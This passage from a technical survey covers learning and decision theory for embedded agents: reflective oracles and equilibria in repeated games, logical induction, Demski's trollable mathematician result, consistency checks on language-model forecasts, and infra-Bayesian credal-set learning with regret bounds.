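A program can ask the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and by the third rule the answer should have been no. If the oracle always answered no, the program would always output 1, and the answer should have been yes. Answering yes 60% of the time fails too, because the program would then output 0 with probability 0.6, and the oracle should always have answered no.

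The oracle can satisfy both rules only by answering yes with probability exactly one half. The program then outputs 1 with probability one half, so neither rule forces an answer and the oracle may randomise. Putnam's recipe for defeating a predictor also does whatever the predictor considers less likely, but it fails here because the oracle's random answers keep the forecast of one half correct.

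The oracle also lets a player find a best response without leaving the class. To choose between two moves, a player could calculate the value of each to more and more decimal places, but this would never reveal an exact tie. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the player instead writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ × (value of the first move − value of the second move + 1)

and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half. If the values are 0.7 and 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle must answer yes and the player makes the first move. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both moves are equally good. The whole procedure is a program that consults the oracle, so it belongs to the class of all such programs.

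The oracle's random answers at ties also allow matching pennies to have an equilibrium among these players. If Ann and Ben each ask the oracle which move is better against the other, its answers are consistent only if both players are indifferent. The oracle therefore randomises its answer to each player with probabilities that make the other indifferent.

### The solutions of 2016 and 2024

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a class that contains every computable policy, including randomized ones, and the Bayes-optimal policies for a very wide range of priors over the class. They also studied agents that have to learn the rules of the game as well as one another's behaviour. In this setting, a grain of truth doesn't guarantee that Bayes-optimal agents will learn to respond well to one another, because they may never try an action that looks ruinous. They therefore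 proved their result for agents that use Thompson sampling. In any computable game, the probability that each such agent's policy is within ε of the best response to the others tends to 1.

The proof treats each agent as a single learner whose world contains the other agents. The class includes worlds with other Thompson samplers in them, so the guarantee for a single Thompson sampler applies to each agent, even if it doesn't know the others exist.

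Kalai and Lehrer, however, had asked about Bayes-optimal players in a known game. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, write that the 2016 paper "did not fully correctly formulate or prove" a solution to that problem. They supply one by constructing a policy in the class that can be used to predict the other players. For each policy in the class, it gives every sequence of moves at least a fixed fraction of the probability that policy gives it. A player who predicts the others this way therefore has a grain of truth, whichever policies in the class they follow. The player's best response is also in the class, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies, and in any computable repeated game the players come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium. The construction also handles players with more than two moves, for which the oracle's answers about the different moves must fit a single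 set of probabilities that add up to 1.

This doesn't contradict Nachbar because the class lacks purity. Wyeth and colleagues describe a policy that goes through a list of all programs. In round t, it queries the oracle for what the t-th program would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is somewhere on the list, so the policy they describe differs from each of them in at least one round.

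The answer to Foster and Young is less satisfying. Their theorem draws payoffs from a continuous range, where almost every number is uncomputable, but Wyeth and colleagues allow only computable payoffs. The oracle also completes the probabilities of programs that may run forever. Because these programs are part of each player's mixture, the oracle can adjust the forecasts until two moves are worth exactly the same, a coincidence to which Foster and Young assign zero probability. The restriction on payoffs is defensible, since any payoff that someone could write down is computable, but it is less clear what would balance the forecasts among real players.

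### Approximating and sharing an oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle. The original existence proof gave no method for finding one, but Leike and colleagues showed that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce successive answers that approach the oracle's. The program lists all possible questions and assigns rough answers to the first few. It runs the programs those questions are about for a limited number of steps to check that the answers don't violate the rules, then searches for more precise answers to a longer list. Each stage takes a finite time, but nobody can tell how close the current answers are to the final ones.

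If two players each stop the search early, their forecasts of each other are therefore not guaranteed to be consistent. The convergence theorems apply to players who consult the finished oracle. A computable player can use an approximation, but the results don't establish how much computing would make it good enough for a particular game.

The players also have to share one oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, which differ in their answers where the rules don't determine one, and Wyeth and colleagues note that any probability distribution over sequences is computable with the help of some reflective oracle. If Ann and Ben used different ones, Ben's policy might not be in Ann's class. Kalai and Lehrer wanted to explain how players with separate beliefs arrive at an equilibrium, but a shared oracle coordinates those beliefs before the first move.

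Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify. They suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture, or for parts of a single mind. An agent that uses the oracle doesn't need the assumption to predict players who don't consult one, because its class contains every computable policy. The assumption matters when the other players are as powerful as the agent, the case the oracle was meant to handle. The construction proves that mutual realizability among equals is consistent, but it gives little reason to expect real learners to achieve it.

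### Agents that predict their own actions

So far each player has predicted the others but not itself, and has not treated its own actions as evidence about which world it is in. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that do both. They are embedded in the world they are learning about, and their candidates are *universes*, each of which gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as for what it observes. The agent therefore updates on its actions just as it does on its observations. If it cooperates, universes in which it was likely to cooperate gain weight, and those may also be universes in which other agents cooperate.

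This matters most when agents resemble one another, as two copies of the same AI model do. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs used above. It assigns probability s to the other player running the same program and so making the same move, and probability 1 − s to the other's move being independent of its own. If the other player is a copy, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. If not, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other does. The expected advantage of cooperating is s − (1 − s), so the agent should cooperate if s exceeds one half.

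This reasoning follows *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would lead the agent to expect the best outcome. *Causal decision theory* considers only what the action causes. Its supporters reply that the agent can't influence the copy's move, since both move at the same time, and that defecting earns 1 more whatever the copy does. The two theories disagree about whether an agent comparing its options should hold the copy's move fixed. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts the evidential view partly because it allows this kind of cooperation and partly because current AI models also learn which events go together, without separating causes from correlations.

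A prior that favours short programs produces such beliefs automatically. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two copies of it takes little more than 1,000 bits, while a universe with two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. The universe with two copies therefore starts with a far larger weight. When the agents are in fact similar, this larger weight also lowers the upper limit on the agent's total log loss, although the actual loss may be well below the limit either way.

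A grain of truth is even harder to obtain here. The true universe includes the agent, and the agent's policy depends on its prior, so changing the prior changes the universe that the prior has to cover. One solution in the paper extends reflective oracles to whole universes. Another replaces the oracle with a *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor whose model class includes programs that use the predictor itself. The paper proves that such a predictor exists.

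Self-prediction can also replace long-range planning. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that considers only its next action and uses a model of itself to predict its later ones. As the agent's choices improve, the self-model learns to predict further improvement. Their results assume that the agent's actual policy is in its class of possible policies, but they didn't construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues constructed one using a reflective oracle.

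Agents that treat their own actions as evidence need not reach a Nash equilibrium, because its definition holds everyone else's policy fixed while one player considers switching. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines two alternatives. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the policies are also the best given how similar the agents really are. With a grain of truth, the agents come to play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. Reaching an embedded equilibrium requires further conditions.

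An agent whose forecasts all come true can still be wrong about what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Suppose two agents cooperate in every round because each believes that if it defected, the other would defect in the same round. All their forecasts come true. The belief is correct if the agents are copies. But if they only happen to behave alike, either could earn 3 instead of 2 in some round by defecting, and neither will find this out while both keep cooperating.

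## Updating with limited computation

Unlike players who consult a reflective oracle, an agent without one has to do its own computation. Exact Bayesian updating requires it to go through every candidate world and know what each one predicts.

Going through every candidate soon becomes impossible. Thirty yes-or-no questions about a house, such as whether the power is on and whether the milk has gone off, have 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) possible combinations of answers, and each further question doubles that number. An agent that gives each combination its own probability has to store about a billion numbers and revise all of them whenever it learns one answer.

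### Fewer numbers

Most facts about a house have little to do with one another, and a *causal graph* takes advantage of this. It has an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects, and the agent stores only the probability of each variable given its direct causes. Suppose a power cut can make the kitchen clock flash and the fridge warm up, and a warm fridge can spoil the milk:

| Event | Direct cause | Probability with the cause | Probability without it |
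|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | none | – | 0.10 |
| Clock flashing | power cut | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Fridge warm | power cut | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Milk spoiled | warm fridge | 0.80 | 0.10 |

These seven numbers replace a table of 16 combinations, and the reduction grows with the number of variables. If each of thirty variables has at most two direct causes, each needs at most four numbers. 120 numbers are then enough to replace a table of about a billion, and adding another such variable requires at most four more.

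The graph also makes updating cheaper, through a method called *message passing*. Suppose the agent finds that the milk has spoiled. It works outwards from the milk, one link at a time:

1. Spoiled milk has a probability of 0.80 if the fridge is warm and 0.10 if it is cold.
2. Averaging over the two states of the fridge, spoiled milk has a probability of 0.73 after a power cut and 0.135 otherwise.
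3. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a power cut rises from 0.10 to 0.375.
4. The probability that the clock is flashing rises from 0.10 to 0.34.

This shortcut gives exactly the same answers as the full table, but only if there is a single route between any two variables. If a power cut could also spoil the milk in some other way, the same evidence would reach "power cut" by two routes, and an agent working link by link could count it twice. Exact methods handle the variables on such a loop together, which again requires an enormous table when many loops overlap.

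John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, use these ideas to describe a Bayesian agent that could fit inside a large world. Its model is like a computer program made of many small causal graphs that call one another. One graph of how a fridge works can be reused for every fridge, and a graph can call itself, so a few lines can describe an endless chain of variables. The agent can represent a world much bigger than its memory if enough of the world's structure repeats.

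Their agent saves computation in several other ways. It expects messages to die out after a few links, because most observations are relevant to few other things. Seeing a bird fly past the window, for example, doesn't help it predict the price of petrol. It also uses *latent variables*, which it never observes directly but uses to explain why other things go together. Suppose it records ten yes-or-no features of plants, such as whether they have bark. A full table of probabilities for every combination of features needs 1,023 numbers. If the features are independent once the agent knows whether the plant is a tree, 21 are enough: one for the probability of a tree and two for each feature.

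When the agent has to choose, it calculates only how the options differ. Someone ordering lunch, for example, can ignore everything that will be the same whichever dish they choose. The agent also stores the results of demanding calculations instead of repeating them.

### Behaviour and internals

Wentworth and Lorell's main claim is that "Bayesian" describes how an agent behaves, not how it works internally. For example, an agent that uses Laplace's rule of succession only has to count heads and tosses, but it makes the same forecasts as an agent that reweights every possible bias of the coin after each toss. The first agent has no list of worlds and doesn't need the concept of a bias. So the Bayesian picture can hold even though nobody has observed a brain or a machine enumerating worlds.

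This is a good reply to the complaint about listing, but a weaker one to the complaint that nobody can calculate the right answers. If no feasible calculation produces the Bayesian forecast, a system can't produce it however its internals are arranged. Coins are easy because two counts summarise everything relevant in the record, but few problems have such a simple summary. Wentworth and Lorell say that they don't have the whole story, and that what message passing should look like in large, complex models is an open problem.

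A realistic agent must also be unsure which causal graph is correct, and there are again too many possibilities to list. Ten variables can form about 4 × 10¹⁸ different causal graphs. Wentworth and Lorell expect program-like models to handle most of this uncertainty, but they don't give a method for updating it.

Stored results can also go out of date. Suppose the agent raises the probability of a power cut to 0.375 but still stores the old probability of 0.10 for a flashing clock. These beliefs contradict each other. A power cut makes the clock flash nine times in ten, so the probability of a flashing clock should be at least 0.9 × 0.375, or about 0.34. The agent can find such conflicts by checking neighbouring values against one another, but repairing them may take a lot of computation. Wentworth and Lorell accept that until the agent repairs them, even its behaviour is not strictly Bayesian.

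### Not knowing what a belief implies

An agent may be unable to work out the predictions of even a compact model. Probability theory doesn't account for this limit. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Take the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so an agent that obeys this law must be as sure of the digit as it is of 1 + 1 = 2. This requirement is called logical omniscience, and *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces complaints about it to I. J. Good in 1950.

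Thinking harder can reveal an unknown digit of pi, but not how a coin tossed out of sight landed. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage asked for a theory that would cover uncertainty about cases like the digit. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) describe his challenge as finding a way to represent uncertainty so that one can learn from mere thinking or computing.

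Limited computation affects decisions too. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between a certain 0.6 and a payment equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. Bayesian decision theory can only recommend calculating the digit and choosing accordingly. Nobody is likely to manage that, and someone who can't predict the digit better than chance should surely take the 0.6.

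Logical uncertainty also interferes with learning about the physical world. Suppose a light flashes red or blue once a day, and an agent considers two hypotheses equally likely: either a fair coin determines each colour, or a known program that takes months to run fixes them all in advance. Until it has run the program, the agent can only guess what the second hypothesis predicts, so it gives each colour a probability of one half under both. After ten flashes, the odds are still even. The agent then finishes the calculation without having seen any more flashes. If the program's output matches all ten, the odds should jump to 1,024 to 1 in favour of the second hypothesis, and a single mismatch should eliminate that hypothesis.

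Demski and Garrabrant describe this as not knowing how much credit to give a belief for its predictions. Garber's answer to the problem of old evidence also relied on learning what a hypothesis implies.

### Treating proofs as observations

Realizability fails from the outset even if the agent assigns computable probabilities to mathematical statements and conditions on each theorem as it finds a proof, because no computable set of probabilities can agree with everything that the axioms of arithmetic imply. Abram Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* proves that someone who shows such an agent only true theorems can push its belief in an unsettled statement up or down as far as they like.

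In the simplest version, the manipulator wants to make the agent doubt a statement A:

1. Find a theorem T that the agent considers at most 50% likely if A is true.
2. Prove to the agent that A implies T. This is true, because T is true whether or not A is.
3. The agent discards every possibility in which A is true and T is false. That removes at least half of A's probability and none of the probability that A is false.

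The odds of A therefore fall by at least half. A suitable T always exists. If it didn't, a program could separate provable statements from refutable ones by checking which ones the agent considers more than 50% likely given A, and logicians have proved that no program can separate them.

Suppose the agent starts out 80% sure of A, or odds of 4 to 1. Ten rounds of this bring the odds down to 1 to 256 or lower. The manipulator can then drive the odds back up by proving that the negation of A implies various theorems, and can alternate between the two steps forever. Demski compares the downward step to learning the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size, and people who hear this sometimes come to doubt the axiom.

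If the agent eventually finds a proof or a refutation of A, its belief settles, but before then it can be almost certain of the wrong answer. Such manipulators are rare, and Demski worries more that an agent could mislead itself through the order in which it looks for proofs. A follow-up post, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, adds that the manipulator doesn't need theorems that halve the odds, since a sequence of weaker ones is enough.

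*An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) describes Sam Eisenstat's solution. His agent assumes that it hears true statements one at a time, each drawn at random from a fixed distribution, skipping any that contradict earlier ones. When a proof arrives, the agent conditions both on the statement being true and on its being the next one drawn. Any unsettled statement could be drawn next, so its probability can never fall below its chance of being drawn. The agent's beliefs also converge, and its final beliefs depend only on which statements it has heard, not on their order. The result doesn't establish that the agent's beliefs are good while it waits for proofs, which is when it needs them.

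### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* addresses that waiting period. Garrabrant and colleagues treat an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. Each statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 0.75. A theorem prover slowly adds to the list of proved statements, and the agent sets new prices every day.

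A *trader* is a program that issues orders each day to buy or sell shares at these prices. Its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. Its shares can be valued in any way that the proofs so far leave open. A trader *exploits* the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents, a trader could buy a share every day. It would risk only what it spent before the proof appeared, and after that it would gain 50 cents a day forever.

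The *logical induction criterion* is that no such trader exploits the market. An agent that satisfies it is a *logical inductor*. The criterion weakens the old Dutch book standard, under which an agent was irrational if a bookmaker could profit from it just by knowing a theorem that the agent didn't. To show that an agent fails the new criterion, the bookmaker has to find the winning bets with an efficient program, and the winnings have to grow without limit.

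Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists. Their algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. List all the traders, and give each a budget that it can't overspend.
2. Combine them into one large trader, with smaller shares for those further down the list.
3. Each day, look for prices at which the combined trader could gain almost nothing, however the open statements turn out.

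The combined trader's possible gains shrink so quickly from day to day that their total stays bounded, so it can't exploit the market. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no single trader can.

The third step works only because a trader's orders must vary smoothly with the prices. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying at 49.9 cents to selling at 50, they would want to trade at every price. Because their orders must change gradually, there is a price in between at which they neither buy nor sell. Reflective oracles avoid similar paradoxes by answering at random.

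Unlike the candidate worlds in a Bayesian mixture, traders don't have to predict everything. If a statement and its negation each cost 40 cents, a trader can buy both and be sure of a profit without understanding either. The shares could also concern things outside mathematics, such as the bits of a webcam image. In Kosoy's example, where only every second bit is predictable, a trader can bet on only those bits.

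### What a logical inductor learns, and how slowly

Many results follow from the criterion by the same kind of argument, that some trader could get rich from any lasting flaw in the prices. Prices can't swing forever, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. In the limit, they satisfy the laws of probability, with theorems at $1 and refutable statements at $0. Statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute have limiting prices strictly between $0 and $1.

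A logical inductor's prices can become accurate long before the claims are proved. Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but no general proof of this exists. The claim about each input is quick to write down and can be proved by running the program, though that may take an enormous time. After some point, the logical inductor is nearly certain by day n that the nth output is 0, 1 or 2, however long the program would take to confirm it. Otherwise, a trader could profit by buying shares in these claims whenever their prices were low and waiting for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

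When no efficient program can find a pattern, the prices reflect frequencies. If late digits of π are unpredictable in this sense, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

All these guarantees hold eventually, but there is no general way to calculate how long they take. Suppose a program could calculate, for every statement and every margin, a day after which the price must stay within that margin of $1 if the statement is a theorem. The price of a statement that isn't a theorem settles below $1, so for a small enough margin it would fall outside the margin at some point after the calculated day. A program could therefore determine whether any given statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking for such a price, but no program can do this for every statement.

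Early prices can therefore be absurd. On day 100, a logical inductor might assign probability 1 both to a program outputting 0 and to the same program outputting 1. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm's running time as "abysmal" and say that it is not for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff's prior, which, unlike their algorithm, is not computable. Users also cannot direct the algorithm to work on a particular conjecture, and it is unclear whether it gives new theories proper credit for explaining old evidence.

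Logical induction defines good reasoning for an agent that doesn't know all the consequences of its beliefs, but it doesn't specify how the agent should use a limited amount of computing time, such as an hour.

### Building on the market

A logical inductor only forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues extend the approach to agents that also choose actions. In their theory, each hypothesis recommends an action and promises a reward, and the agent makes its own estimate of the reward it will get. The agent must meet two conditions:

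- In the long run, its estimates don't exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take either a known payment or a payment equal to some remote binary digit of π. One hypothesis recommends the known payment and promises exactly that amount. The agent would always receive the promised amount by following it, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least as high. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, following this hypothesis earns slightly more on average than it promises, so the agent's estimate can't stay below 0.49 either. The same holds for promises closer to one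 half. Since the agent can't keep overestimating, it has to earn what it estimates. It therefore learns to choose the known payment when it is 0.6 and the digit when the known payment is 0.4.

The agent may choose badly for a long time at first, and it considers only the reward from its current choice. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could settle the right odds for a bet on one particular conjecture. Repeated testing is also dangerous in a world with traps. In the example of the two doors, a hypothesis that predicts a reward of 1 for going right would force the agent to try the right-hand door, whatever lay behind it.

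Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests using logical inductors when programs can read one another's code. The inductor's price for a share in "my opponent cooperates" would give a program a degree of confidence in that claim before it had a proof. A program that cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate can distinguish only between "proved" and "not proved".

Researchers also use the idea of a trader to test language models, although this needs much less than the full theory. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures the profit a trader could guarantee from a model's answers to related questions, such as whether an event will happen and whether it won't. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, limits traders to bets on a small number of linked claims. For any fixed limit, a computer can check for guaranteed profits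 reasonably quickly. Checking that a whole set of beliefs is consistent is *NP-complete*, which means it is one of a large family of problems with no known fast general method.

Dragonevskiy tested small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that a trader could make guaranteed profits of up to 0.15 per unit staked by betting on reformatted or negated versions of the same question. Training a model against this kind of trader cut the profit from negations about a hundredfold, but half of the training runs ended in uninformative answers. A model can avoid guaranteed losses on a claim and its negation by giving each 50%, but those probabilities don't indicate which is true. Adding a penalty for poor calibration prevented the uninformative answers. Even so, the largest model became nearly certain of most of its answers as its measured inconsistency approached zero, and the training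 did not reduce factual errors.

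## Sets of probability distributions in place of one prior

An agent that can't describe its whole world could work with partial descriptions. For example, "every second bit is 0" leaves the other bits open, so it corresponds to a set of probability distributions.

### Choosing by the worst case

A *credal set* is a nonempty set of probability distributions that is convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and closed (it includes its boundary). Suppose an urn holds 100 red and black balls, and an agent knows only that at most 25 are red. Its credal set contains every distribution that gives red a probability from 0 to 0.25. The agent doesn't consider some members of the set more likely than others. Economists call this *Knightian* uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from ordinary risk in 1921.

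An agent with a set of probability distributions can't calculate a single expected payoff for each action. It usually follows the *maximin* rule instead, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put into its modern form in 1989. The agent finds the lowest expected payoff of each action over the whole set, then takes the action for which this lowest value is highest. Because the agent compares expected payoffs rather than worst possible outcomes, a small chance of disaster doesn't automatically rule out an action.

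A Bayesian who considered every number of red balls from 0 to 25 equally likely would average them and give red a probability of 0.125. This agent would buy a ticket that pays 1 if red is drawn for any price below 0.125 and sell one for any price above that. The maximin agent won't pay anything for the ticket, because there may be no red balls, and won't sell it for less than 0.25, so it doesn't trade at prices between 0 and 0.25.

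### A bet against a predictor

Since 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have been developing *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning based on credal sets. A betting game from its literature illustrates the motivation. There are two yes-or-no questions, and the four possible pairs of answers are equally likely. In each round a predictor, Omega, asks Bob one of the questions. Bob can bet on yes, bet on no or decline to bet. A correct bet pays 1.1 and a wrong one costs 1. Omega knows the answers and can foresee how Bob would bet on each question.

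Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice of question has nothing to do with the answers. He expects to gain 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 per bet, so he accepts. But whatever answers Bob would give to the two questions, both would be right only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega asks a question that he will get wrong. His average gain is therefore 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475 per bet.

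Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that includes every way Omega's choice might depend on the answers. In one of its distributions, Omega asks a question whose answer is no whenever there is one, and she too would lose 0.475 on average if she planned to say yes to both questions. Every other plan to bet has a similar worst case. Declining earns 0 under every distribution, so she declines.

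Her decision depends on Omega's foresight. If Ingrid could choose her answer by tossing a coin that Omega couldn't predict, she would be right half the time whichever question Omega asked. She would then bet under maximin.

To save Bob, a model class would need to include a world in which his chance of being right depends on how he bets, such as "whatever I answer, I am wrong three quarters of the time". Such a world is legitimate, because worlds can respond to the agent's actions, and it is simple enough to belong to any wide class. Being more suspicious of Omega's choice would not be enough. Under any single distribution over questions and answers, either yes or no has a probability of at least one half once Omega has asked, so betting on the likelier answer seems to gain at least 0.05.

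Suppose Bob gives this world a prior of 1% and his original assumption 99%. Each lost bet multiplies the odds of the new world by 1.5 and each win halves them. If he considers only the current round, he will decline the bet once the new world's probability passes about 10%, which takes about 20 rounds on average and costs him about 9. Infra-Bayesians object that this world has an odd causal structure, as if Bob's answers changed the facts. That is a flaw in his understanding, but he can still make the right decision.

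So the game shows that Bob's class was too narrow, not that every Bayesian would keep losing. Ingrid's advantage is that she doesn't need to guess Omega's strategy. Bob's extra world describes one strategy, and Omega might use another, whereas Ingrid is safe against all of them from the first round. But if Omega does choose questions at random, she gives up 0.05 per round.

An agent can also account for a predictor without Knightian uncertainty. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested their agent on Newcomb's problem. One box always contains 1, and a second contains 10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the second box. The agent correctly took only the second box whenever the predictor was right more than 55% of the time. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy,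 so there was no worst case to guard against. It succeeded because it evaluated whole policies, including how the predictor would respond to each.

### Hypotheses that are themselves sets

An agent with one fixed credal set can be safe but can't learn that Omega is harmless. In infra-Bayesianism, the agent has many hypotheses, each of which gives a credal set for every action. The true world only has to be consistent with one of these hypotheses.

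*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities can describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well. People are much harder to describe this way, partly because they react to what the robot has done. A hypothesis can specify how the objects behave and give only a set of possible distributions for the people's behavior. The distribution that applies may then change at every step, even in response to the robot.

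Each hypothesis has a maximin value, the highest average reward that an agent could guarantee if it knew the hypothesis was true. The agent's *regret* is the total it would earn at that rate minus the total it expects to earn. If several hypotheses are true, an agent with low regret on all of them will do about as well as the one with the highest maximin value guarantees.

Ingrid could have one hypothesis that Omega chooses questions in any way at all, under which she can guarantee an average of 0 per round, and another that Omega tosses a coin, under which she can guarantee 0.05. She can do well under both by betting until she is 100 down and then stopping for good. Over 10,000 rounds, she then loses at most about 0.01 per round, whatever Omega does. If Omega tosses a coin, she wins about 500 on average, and her chance of stopping early is about one in 10,000.

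### Updating without abandoning the plan

The obvious way to update a credal set, which is to apply Bayes' rule to each member and then take the worst case again, can make an agent abandon its own plan. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins 1. If it isn't, the agent is told so and bets on red or black, winning 1 if the bet is correct.

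Before the draw, planning to bet on black is better. That plan wins on black or yellow, so it wins with probability 2/3 whatever the proportion of black to yellow balls. The plan to bet on red wins on red or yellow, which has a probability of only 1/3 if there are no yellow balls. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, the obvious method reverses this ranking. The probability of red is still at least 1/3, but the probability of black might be zero, because the 60 other balls might all be yellow. The agent switches to red, even though it had already planned for this news.

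The infra-Bayesian rule makes two changes. It leaves the probabilities of the remaining outcomes as they were, without scaling each distribution up to 1, and it adds what the agent expected to win from the outcomes that didn't happen. In this case, those are the yellow balls:

| The 60 other balls | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on black |
|---|---|---|
| All black | 30/90 + 0 = 1/3 | 60/90 + 0 = 2/3 |
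| All yellow | 30/90 + 60/90 = 1 | 0 + 60/90 = 2/3 |

The worst cases are again 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black, so the agent keeps to its plan. With only one distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, where their agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one.

One drawback of this rule is that it mixes beliefs with goals. A Bayesian's posterior doesn't depend on what the agent wants, but here the agent has to know its payoffs before it can update. It may also seem strange to care about yellow balls after learning that the ball isn't yellow. The defence is that the agent chose its plan for the guarantee it offered at the start, and loses that guarantee if it abandons the plan partway through.

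### Regret bounds

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) proved the first regret bounds for this kind of learning. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options, or "arms", such as slot machines. For hypotheses defined by linear equations, regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T. Average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and after a million rounds it is about a tenth of what it was after ten thousand.

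Appel and Kosoy improved this bound so that it grows in proportion to the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class, rather than the square of that number. They also proved a √T bound for tasks that run for several steps and then restart, where the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Over a million repetitions, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

The forecasting method resembles the market in a logical inductor. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits when the market's forecasts fall outside that hypothesis's set. Another, pessimistic bettor profits when the forecasts predict more reward than the agent receives. The method sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant, so none of them can profit forever. With N hypotheses, the total squared distance between the forecasts and the true hypothesis's set is at most ln(2N/δ), except with probability δ. For 1,000 hypotheses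 and a 1% chance of failure, the limit is about 12, however long the agent runs. This bound closely resembles the log(1/w) bound for ordinary Bayesian mixtures.

These algorithms may need an impractical amount of computation. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found one that achieves √T regret in a reasonable time for a special case, in which linear equations relate the chosen arm to the average outcome. A simpler version of their learner, with T^(2/3) regret, starts with a very small estimate of which average outcomes are possible and repeats three steps:

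1. Choose the arm with the best worst case according to the current estimate, or any arm for which the estimate contains no outcome yet.
2. Play that arm for a block of rounds and average the outcomes.
3. If the average lies outside the estimate, enlarge the estimate to include it.

The estimate starts out too small, so its worst cases are too optimistic. As a result, the learner either earns about what it expected or discovers a new possibility, and it can make only a limited number of these discoveries. Unlike a Bayesian, who starts with many candidates and discards them, this learner adds possibilities only when it observes them. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard.

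Partial hypotheses can also help with pure prediction. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a learner that predicts a set of possible symbols, such as those that could legally come next in a computer program. A prediction is correct if it includes the symbol that appears and nothing that the true hypothesis forbids. Depending on the class of hypotheses, the number of mistakes the best learner makes in N rounds stays below a constant, grows roughly as √N, or grows in proportion to N. The √N case doesn't occur in the standard theory, where each hypothesis names one symbol.

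None of this solves the problem of the two doors, one of which might lock behind the agent forever. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes such traps as an open question for both theories.

### Keeping the model but distrusting it

Economists have developed a more modest remedy, in which the decision maker keeps an ordinary model but also considers distributions close to it. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a version in 2001 that gives each action the value

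lowest, over all distributions p, of (expected payoff under p + λ × KL divergence of p from the model)

The second term penalizes distributions that are far from the model. If λ is very large, only the model matters, but a small λ makes the agent take seriously even distant distributions under which it would do badly. With KL divergence measured in natural logarithms, Bob would decline his apparently favourable bet if λ were below about 11, even if he knew nothing about Omega.

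*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) extends this to a decision maker with several models. It distinguishes "structured" models, which people propose for substantive reasons, from the unstructured models around them, which serve only as a "protective belt" against error. The penalty for an unstructured model depends on its distance from the structured ones.

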